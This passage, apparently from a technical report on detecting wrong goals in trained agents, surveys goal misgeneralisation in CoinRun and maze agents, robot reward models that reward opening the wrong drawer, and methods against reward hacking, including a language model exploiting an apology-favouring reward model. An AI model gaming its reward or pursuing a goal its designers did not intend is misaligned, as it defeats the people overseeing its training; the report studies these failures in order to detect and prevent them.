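More consistency conditions might rule out features as arbitrary as "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a capable language model probably also represents what other people believe. A political group's beliefs can satisfy the rules of logic about as well as the truth does, so a probe that finds them could pass the additional tests too. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this problem.

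### Witnesses who agree

Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a standard objection to this view: for every coherent system of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. The corridor has the same problem, since each of its 31 possible sets of success cells has its own coherent row of values.

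In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave an example that seems to favour coherence. Several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence, but false witnesses could have told so many different stories that their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence. Lewis added that each witness must have some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour, in a 1985 defence of coherentism, argued that the example shows independence is enough without it.

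Suppose ten people are equally likely to have committed a crime, and one of them is John. Each witness has a 10% chance of knowing who did it, and otherwise names one of the ten at random. After one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 19%. A second independent witness raises it to 33%, and a third to 51%. If the second and third only repeat what they heard from the first, the probability stays at 19%. If all the witnesses are guessing, it stays at 10% however many name John.

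Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right about the general case, following an earlier argument by Michael Huemer. If a report does not change the probability of a claim, the witness was equally likely to make it whether the claim is true or false. If the witnesses are also independent, their combined reports are equally likely in both cases, so together they don't change the probability. Huemer later rejected his argument and proposed different definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. Under those definitions, individually worthless reports can become useful in combination, but he did not show that they always do.

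Five critics trained on the same labels are like five people who heard a story from the same witness, so their agreement adds little evidence about what the designers want. Running more internal checks on one critic is like questioning one witness again. This can expose contradictions, but not a mistake that the witness repeats every time.

### Is more coherence better?

Even with independent and partly credible witnesses, a more coherent set of reports isn't always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a result of this kind in 2003, and Olsson proved another in 2005. Two cases illustrate the idea behind Olsson's proof. Two witnesses name John in both, but the first case has ten suspects and the second has two. The agreement is more striking with ten suspects, so some measures of coherence score it higher.

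| Chance that a witness knows | Probability of guilt, ten suspects | Probability of guilt, two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 93% | 90% |

A measure that scores the ten-suspect case higher ranks the cases wrongly when witnesses have a 10% chance of knowing, and one that scores the two-suspect case higher ranks them wrongly when the chance is 50%. Only a measure that scores both cases the same avoids ranking them wrongly, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Bovens and Hartmann used a similar strategy with two sets of three claims, choosing a level of reliability at which the less coherent set is more likely to be true.

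Critics of these results mostly dispute what the proofs hold constant. In the table, for example, John starts with a 10% chance of guilt in one case and 50% in the other. Bovens and Hartmann's proof keeps the starting probability the same, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Holding more things constant could save the claim that coherence indicates truth, but at some point the claim would be true by definition.

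Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest a more moderate conclusion. For almost all of the established measures, higher coherence went with higher probability in most but not all cases. In his encyclopedia entry, last substantially revised in 2025, Olsson also notes that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. Olsson is a party to the dispute, so the entry's account of the replies comes from one side.

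### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

The best evidence that consistency can predict accuracy in AI systems comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events and applied ten checks. If a model gives each main party a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election, a trader could bet against both forecasts and make a guaranteed profit. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the size of this profit.

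They compared it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The questions came from prediction platforms and news articles, and their outcomes were already known. A positive correlation in this table means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

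| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With a second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical sampling, the correlations for all ten checks together were 0.85 and 0.66. These correlations are substantial, so internal checks can provide some information about accuracy.

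These correlations come from few forecasters, however, and Paleka and colleagues left out any whose Brier score was worse than 0.25. More capable models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks in the table. General ability probably explains much of the relationship between consistency and accuracy, though perhaps not all of it.

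Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers until they fitted together. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

Some of the checks are also very easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues mention that a forecaster can pass three of them by answering 50% to everything. By the conditions they list, it would pass seven of the ten. It would fail the check in the top row of the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three checks that this forecaster fails also had the three highest correlations with the Brier score on the news questions, when inconsistency was measured by guaranteed profit. A check is probably more informative if a forecaster needs some knowledge to pass it.

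But making the checks logically harder would not rule out forecasts that are consistent but false. A forecaster with one detailed but false picture of the future could give 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. It would pass all ten checks and still have a terrible Brier score. The models in the experiment, by contrast, had all learned from text about the same world, and presumably differed mainly in how well they had learned it. A critic trained competently on the wrong reward is more like the forecaster with the false picture, so the correlations are better evidence about a critic's skill than about its goal.

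## Trained agents with the wrong goal and what their internals showed

The corridor critic is a made-up example, and how real networks behave with the wrong goal is partly an empirical question. Researchers have trained game-playing agents that learned a wrong goal from a correct reward, and robots that learned one from a reward model based on a wrong interpretation of the instruction. Some internal signals indicated a fault, but usually because the researchers had added information that the agent lacked.

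### An agent that runs past the coin

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The levels varied enough that the agents had to learn general skills, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

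The test levels had the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, so this is goal misgeneralisation. The coin did influence the agents somewhat, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often in the tests, and more often still when the share was larger. That 2% was still 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, and in nearly all of them the reward was somewhere other than the end.

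### What the critic valued

Each agent had an actor and a critic, which shared the layers that process the image. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its values for 950 images, with and without a visible coin, from different stages of the levels. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the value were less clear. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but the coin may have mattered a little.

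In the training levels, a high value near the end wall is a good forecast because the 10 points are close, so a critic like this can have small Bellman residuals on its training data. Langosco and colleagues did not measure residuals or compare critics. The triangle inequality test would not apply, because the CoinRun critic takes no goal as input. They do report that the agents behaved consistently across random seeds, so an ensemble whose members differed only in their seeds would probably have agreed on the wrong goal. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the actors' behaviour, not the critics' values.

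The image comparison required no new reward labels, but someone had to think of varying the coin. A critic that doesn't respond to the coin is faulty only if the designers care about the coin.

### Through the wall

The agent's behaviour fits at least two wrong goals, "move right" and "go to the end wall". Both lead to the same behaviour in every normal level, because the wall stops the agent. Langosco and colleagues told them apart by letting the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's value peaked when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. But the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. An actor that pursued high values would have stayed just left of the wall or returned there.

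This mismatch is internal and visible without a new reward label. The same can happen in the corridor if we add cells 5 and 6. A critic that has learned cell 4 as the goal, instead of the coin, gives the new cells values of −1 and −2. An actor that has learned to walk right until blocked matches this critic perfectly in the original five cells. In the longer corridor, it walks past cell 4 to cell 6 while the critic's value drops from 0 to −2.

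Comparing the actor with the critic could therefore reveal a fault that tests of the critic alone would miss. But the mismatch appeared only after the researchers altered the environment in a way that separated the two wrong goals, and it did not identify the intended goal of reaching the coin. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. If the actor had also learned to go to the wall, it would still have run past the coin, but it would have stopped at the wall and matched the critic.

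Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor can pursue the wrong goal even when the critic has learned the true values.

### Cheese, gems and keys

The same researchers found similar failures in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Varying the cheese's position helped less than placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels, perhaps because an agent loses little by heading for the corner when the cheese is always near it.

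Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. In a test maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line blocked its way to the gem. This is harder to call a wrong goal, because "yellow things" and "diagonal lines" fit the training data equally well. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on which goal its designers intended.

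The last environment had keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, and the agent learned to value keys even though they were only a means to the goal. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

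### A score for goal-directedness

These agents look purposeful, and Langosco and colleagues tried to measure how goal-directed they are. Their method compares two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. In the first, the agent is heading for some goal square, with occasional random moves. In the second, the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule mapping whatever lies in front of it to a move. The score is the probability of the goal-directed explanation, given the path.

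They tested the method on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, which imitate different kinds of agent, and not on trained agents.

| Scripted path | Score |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 0.0674 |

The score separates competent from incompetent behaviour, but gives the right and wrong goals the same result. The same calculation can also estimate which square a path is heading for. That would tell an engineer which goal the agent is pursuing, but the engineer would still have to compare that goal with what the designers want. The researchers' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation makes this comparison explicit by requiring a low reward in the test environment as well as goal-directed behaviour.

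### Orderly preferences outside training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how such goals form in 108 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on two objects, one after the other. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

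They wanted to know whether these choices were coherent, in the sense that a single score per object could explain them:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should prefer the first to the second 73% of the time, the second to the third equally often, and the first to the third 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

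The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, and some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, yet the agents' preferences were still consistent. This tested the agents' behaviour, not their critics, but it extends the earlier argument to new situations because an agent can be coherent even about choices that its designers never specified.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so an engineer can't safely assume that one kind of feature always has more influence. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object did not share them. An engineer who has only the log from the final stage of training may therefore be unable to tell where some of the agent's values came from.

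Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Designers could use it to spot a likely wrong goal before they deploy an agent. The model relies on outside data, the recorded behaviour of other agents in the test mazes, and a person still has to judge which predicted preferences are unwanted.

Other work tries to prevent the problem by choosing training levels differently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual training objective, which maximises the average reward over training levels, with one that minimises the largest regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. If one level in a thousand has the coin in an unusual place, and ignoring it there loses 10 points, the largest regret is 10 but the average loss is only 0.01, which an imperfect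 training process can easily leave uncorrected.

The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when a system approximately optimises average performance, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, standard training on randomised levels produced misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the policy the theory describes. Regret depends on the reward, so this protection assumes that the reward is correct in every level and that the coin can move in the set of levels used.

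### CriticHack

The failure in CoinRun was easy to notice because the test reward collapsed. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that grows while performance on the intended task improves. The "critic" of the title is a visual reward model, not a value function. It assesses from camera images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. In this report's terms, it is a learned goal interpretation.

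Luo and colleagues took a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further in simulation, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that receives the instruction and eight images. The main task was to open the middle one of several drawers. The simulator recorded the actual outcome of each run. A run was a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and a *wrong-object failure* if the task failed and the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

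They repeated the training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and with the simulator's own measure of task completion. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test runs per trained policy, with an uncertainty of roughly ±3 to 5 points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
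| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

An engineer who watched only the success rate would have thought all three had worked. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, which was tested in 120 trials per reward. Training on Robometer raised successes from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised wrong-object failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. After training on task completion, wrong-object failures were at 10.0%.

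### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, engineers often check whether a reward model scores successes above failures. For Robometer, the probability that a random success outscored a random failure was 0.85, which looks good. But the initial policy's 424 failures included only 72 wrong-object failures. Successes outscored these with a probability of 0.539, barely better than chance, and outscored the other 352 failures with a probability of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

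(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 = 0.85

Most failed runs made little progress towards opening anything, so they were easy to recognise and hid the difficult cases. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

The success rate rose because training compares each outcome with everything else the policy does. Luo and colleagues use a standard result for training that maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under this objective makes each run more or less frequent according to its score r:

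new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(r/β)

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average for all runs. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every run had the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30% of runs and wrong-object failures from 14% to about 23%, while the other failures would become less frequent. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common without the reward model scoring the wrong drawer above the right one.

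In a more restricted form of training, some policies concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, which was often opening the wrong drawer. Most failures then involved the wrong object, and success stopped rising and fell, as in ordinary reward over-optimisation.

The policy's training also used a value network that forecast Robometer's scores. Luo and colleagues did not test the network's consistency, but small residuals would have shown only that it forecast those scores well. Comparing the two reward models might not have helped. RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95, so both models scored the wrong drawer about as highly as the right one. Language reward models have also shown shared errors.

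### Predicting and repairing the failure

An engineer can use the rule about average scores to predict the failure before training begins. The engineer runs the initial policy, labels each run by outcome, and checks whether the reward model scores wrong-object failures higher than the runs those failures could replace. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any other run. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy. The policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

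Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would cause trouble in one of three cube arrangements, where its average score was 0.67 for decoy stacks and 0.55 for target stacks. Training raised the share of runs with decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Across both tasks, the check was correct in all nine studies, seven of them predicted in advance.

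The check needs relatively little data: it used 120 to 512 labelled runs, compared with 5,040 runs of training. It is not an internal check, because the labels come from outside the agent. The simulator provided them here, and a person could provide them for a physical robot by watching videos. The check also requires someone to suspect wrong-object failures and define them.

The repair needs no outcome labels. After each simulated run, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place and renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. A robot that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on task completion. But the programmer must specify which drawer the instruction names, which is what Robometer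 got wrong. If the programmer had listed the upper drawer as the target, the repaired scores would have rewarded the wrong goal.

### Signals in hidden states

A policy's own network may contain information that its reward model lacks. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, looked for it in language models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that the layers compute for a text. To illustrate how hidden states could identify over-optimised answers, they compared those of 16 outputs from one model, eight over-optimised and eight normal. The outputs were already grouped before the comparison, so it does not test whether hidden states could have sorted them on their own. Sixteen examples would also be too few to estimate such a detector's error rate.

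Huang and colleagues also found that pairs of answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, and that the gap widened in deeper layers. They therefore built a reward model that takes the policy's hidden states as input along with the text. After each reinforcement learning step, they updated the reward model without new preference labels. For each question, they used the answers it had scored highest and lowest, treating the higher-scoring one as better.

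The original reward model was correct on 72.3% of a test set of labelled preferences. Adding hidden states without further training lowered accuracy to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with another, but after the updates it reached 77.4% and 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise made the trained language model worse, so these internal signals did contribute to the improvement.

The improvement started from a reward model already trained on preference data, and that model's scores determined which answer in each new training pair counted as better. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies, which a language model then learned to exploit. If the highest-scoring answer is an apology, the update treats it as the better answer. The method may help a mostly correct reward model keep up with a changing policy, but it has no obvious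 way to correct a preference that was wrong from the start.

### Rejecting experience that looks harmful

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use a critic more directly, to decide what an agent should learn from. They work with agents that store experience and train on it repeatedly. The agent also learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action. When an observed reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the method goes through four steps:

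1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. It scores the runs with the current reward model and critic, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

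For a run of n steps, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards plus the critic's value for where the run ends:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

One test environment rewards an agent for moving a box upwards, but it also has a faulty cell that gives 5 points, and the highest-scoring way to use that cell moves the box down. An ordinary agent learns to exploit the cell. With the new method, the agent first trains in a version without the faulty cell. When it later comes across the 5 points, a copy of the agent that learns from them moves the box down. The current reward model and critic give this behaviour a low score, so the agent discards the experience.

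Across seven environments, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults. The method had to look ahead to work. In a variant that compared policies after only one training step, the bad experience had little visible effect until the critic had begun to assign it high value, and by then the critic and the reward model both scored it highly.

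The protection depends heavily on early training data in which the agent never exploits the fault. The researchers obtained such data by removing the fault from the four grid worlds and by using random actions in the three robot simulations, where these were unlikely to trigger it. In the box environment, 300 steps of this early training were enough for every seed, but without any, the method did no better than an ordinary agent. Freezing the reward model after early training, without screening any experience, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven environments. Much of the protection therefore came from clean data, though screening made a large difference where the frozen model contained errors.

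In one grid world, a bucket made every tomato look watered. The method worked there only when the researchers also gave it a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes had really been watered.

### A goal that was wrong from the start

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the method rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the agent's scores. These errors are measured against the intended reward, so a wrong goal makes ε large. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a reward model that labels the wrong cell as success is off by 1 at that cell, and the critic can be off by up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. This bounds ε at 10, so the proof guarantees rejection only for losses of more than 20. With rewards between −1 and 0, the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 10, so the guarantee never applies.

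The paper acknowledges that if the agent already values a misspecified reward, the method may accept experience that makes the agent worse. In its example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. A reward model that had learned to value boosts would give this behavior a high score.

The method could also preserve a wrong goal despite correct evidence. An agent whose early data always had the coin in cell 4 might learn a reward model for reaching cell 4 rather than the coin. If the coin then moved to cell 2 and a working sensor recorded success there, the reward would differ from the prediction and trigger the comparison. The copy that learned from the sensor would stop at the coin. The reward model would predict another −1 for every step it stayed there, so the agent would probably discard the sensor's reading. Opryshko and colleagues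 warn that a poor starting point can "entrench bad preferences", and suggest human demonstrations as another source of early data.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran the triangle inequality, Bellman residual and ensemble tests on an agent known to have the wrong goal. Doing so would require a goal-conditioned critic, which accepts both "coin" and individual cells as goals, and a maze small enough for researchers to compute the true costs. They could train three groups of agents with the same network and the same amount of experience:

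- agents with a correct reward and a coin that moves during training
- agents with a correct reward and a coin that always lies in one corner
- agents with a moving coin and a success test that wrongly checks for the corner

The researchers would first move the coin and watch each agent to confirm which goal it had learned. They would then run all three tests on each group's own training data with its own labels. They could set each test's threshold so that 95% of critics with the right goal pass, then count how many critics with the wrong goal also pass. These pass rates are needed to calculate how much evidence a pass gives about the goal.

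Next, they would repeat the triangle and ensemble tests in mazes with the coin moved, still without new labels, and compare each actor with its critic as in the permeable-wall experiment. How often critics in the second group would disagree with one another is the most uncertain result. Agents in CoinRun behaved consistently across seeds, which suggests that disagreement would be rare, but nobody has measured it in the critics themselves. They would also calculate residuals for the moved coin using a correct success test, as a comparison with outside evidence.

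Distinguishing a 95% pass rate from an 80% pass rate takes roughly 75 critics per group, by the usual statistical standards. Training each CoinRun agent takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so 225 agents (three groups of 75) would take about 6,750 hours. Smaller mazes would need much less computing time. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in all, using 3 million training steps per stage, compared with 200 million steps for CoinRun.

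## Which outside data can determine the goal

Researchers who ran that experiment would know the intended goal because they would have chosen it. Engineers usually have to infer it from what people provide, such as demonstrations, comparisons between two runs, or labels that mark a situation as a success or a failure. Each of these can serve as an *anchor*, a source of evidence about the intended goal that neither the critic nor its training signal produced. Some anchors can determine the goal with a few labels in the right places, while others remain consistent with several goals however much data an engineer collects.

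### When unlimited data fit several rewards

Suppose a person walks along the corridor to the coin in cell 4. "Reach the coin" and "reach cell 4" both explain the walk, and a million more walks with the coin in the same place would not show which goal the person has. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*, meaning that several reward functions fit even an unlimited amount of such data.

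Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a kind of data as a function f that turns the true reward into what an observer sees. The observer cannot distinguish two rewards R₁ and R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This matters only if it affects what the engineer does with the reward. Let g be the function that turns a reward into the engineer's final product, such as a best policy. The data are sufficient if, for all pairs of rewards,

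f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Both readings of the walk have the same best policy while the coin stays in cell 4, so the ambiguity is harmful only once the coin can move.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The simplest ambiguity concerns units. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that the reward functions R and αR + c have the same best policies in every environment, for any positive α and any constant c. They therefore rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

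Their agents act forever, but a run in the corridor ends when the agent reaches the coin, so adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy. If a programmer adds 2 to the reward of −1 per step, the agent earns 1 for every step before it reaches the coin, and the best policy is never to reach it.

*Potential shaping* is a larger family of harmless changes:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

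The potential Φ can be any function of the state that is 0 where runs end. Over a run from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted extra terms add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials in between cancel. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is 0 if the run ends, and shrinks to 0 if γ is below 1 and the run continues forever. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change. Every Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same.

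In the corridor with the coin in cell 4 and γ = 1, suppose Φ is −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 from cell 0 to cell 4. The new reward is −1 + 1 = 0 for each step to the right and −1 − 1 = −2 for each step to the left. Someone reading this reward would see only a penalty for walking left and no reference to a coin, but the best walk is unchanged.

Another ambiguity arises when outcomes are random. Skalse and colleagues call it *S′-redistribution*, where S′ is the random next state. It allows any change that preserves the average reward of each action in each state:

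E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)]

If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, a reward of 0 for A and 10 for B has the same average as 10 for A and 0 for B. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

The widest family, *optimality-preserving transformations*, keeps only the best actions fixed. It allows any new reward R′ for which some function Ψ satisfies

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

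with equality exactly when a is a best action under the old reward. Ψ becomes the new value function. This resembles the construction that finds a reward for any critic, with the added requirement that the best actions stay best. It can still reorder all the others. Three actions worth 10, 9 and 0 might become worth 10, 0 and 9. That makes no difference to an agent that finds the best action, but a large one to an agent whose training stops at the second best.

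### What each kind of data leaves open

The table combines results from Skalse and colleagues with results from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). It applies when data are unlimited, the model of how people produce the data is correct, and the agent will work in the same environment.

| Data | What they leave undetermined | Enough to find a best policy? |
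|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that show every best action in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes, but usually not to rank the other policies |
| Noisy-rational behaviour in every state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes, and to rank all policies |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
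| Noisy comparisons of pieces of runs | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of runs | Scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero | Not always |

"Noisy-rational" here means that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's Q-value minus that of the best action, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. With β = 1, the person takes an action worth 1 less than the best about 37% as often as the best one. We can therefore infer how much value a mistake loses from how often people make it. These choices cannot reveal potential shaping, because it lowers both Q-values by Φ(s) and leaves A unchanged.

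Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones for the same reason. In the standard model, the probability that a person prefers the second of two runs is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₂ − G₁)))

where G₁ and G₂ are the runs' total rewards. If people prefer the second run 73% of the time and β = 1, it is worth about 1 more. A person who never makes mistakes would prefer it 100% of the time whether it was worth 1 more or 50 more.

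That missing information can change the best choice. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3, and an agent can take the middle one for certain or gamble between the other two at even odds. The gamble is worth 1.5, so it is better than the certain option. If the middle outcome is instead worth 2, the certain option is better. Error-free comparisons rank the outcomes in the same order in both cases.

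Demonstrations can also be less complete than those assumed in the table. If two routes are equally short and the demonstrator always takes the one on the left, an observer cannot tell whether the one on the right is just as good.

A change of environment weakens most of these guarantees. In the S′-redistribution example, both rewards averaged 5 when A and B were equally likely. If the new environment leads to A 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when data cannot rule out S′-redistribution, a reward that fits them can give any average to actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state.

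### Watching people in several environments

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study demonstrators who maximise reward plus a bonus of weight λ for keeping their choices varied. For any policy π that such a demonstrator might follow, and any function v from states to numbers, exactly one reward makes π the best policy and v its value function:

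R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The observed policy therefore contains no information about the value function. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With five cells and two actions in each, there are 10 rewards to find. The policy supplies one independent number per cell, the probability of going right, so five numbers remain undetermined, corresponding to the five values a critic would estimate.

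Observing behaviour in a second environment can rule out rewards that fit the first equally well. Suppose a person keeps walking into room B, from which a door leads to room C. The person may like B or may only be passing through. If someone locks the door to C and the person still walks into B, B itself must be attractive. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two environments, or two demonstrators who discount the future differently, can determine the reward up to a constant. The demonstrators must share a reward, and the observer must know their policies, λ, the discount factors and how each environment responds to actions.

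The environments must also differ in a way that lets the data distinguish the true reward from others. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same new reward, the data cannot distinguish the two rewards. Changing only the color of the walls would not help, because the same potential would work before and after. Even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the environments are nearly identical.

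Amin and Singh asked how few environments are enough if an experimenter can design them freely. Their method first offers the demonstrator a choice between staying in one state and moving to another. Each experiment can test many pairs at once, so it eliminates about half of the remaining candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. For the corridor's 25 combinations of agent and coin position, finding the best and worst states would take about five experiments each, and estimating every other reward to within 0.01 would take about seven more.

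This experimenter can send a demonstrator from any state to any other, which Amin and Singh acknowledge is unrealistic. In a simulation, they limited the experimenter to building walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest 0. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.97 with the better of two random ways of choosing mazes, and 0.27 when they chose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible.

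Running the same experiments on a trained agent instead of a person would reveal the agent's goal. An engineer would still need evidence from people to know whether that goal was the intended one.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All these results assume that people behave as the model predicts. Skalse and Abate ask when a wrong model still leads to a reward that is equivalent to the true one for the engineer's purpose. For a model that would work on people who fit it, the condition they prove is that, whatever the true reward is, people's actual behaviour must be what the model would predict for some equivalent reward.

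Suppose a learner assumes β = 1, but people choose more reliably, with β = 2. The learner's model predicts exactly this behaviour for a doubled reward, so the learner infers 2R instead of R. Both rewards have the same best policy.

An error about patience can do more damage. Suppose a person can walk one step to a prize worth 1 or five steps to a prize worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.5, the prizes' discounted values are 0.5 and about 0.09, so the person takes the near one. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers from this choice that, before discounting, the near prize is worth at least 96% as much as the far one, when the true figure is 33%.

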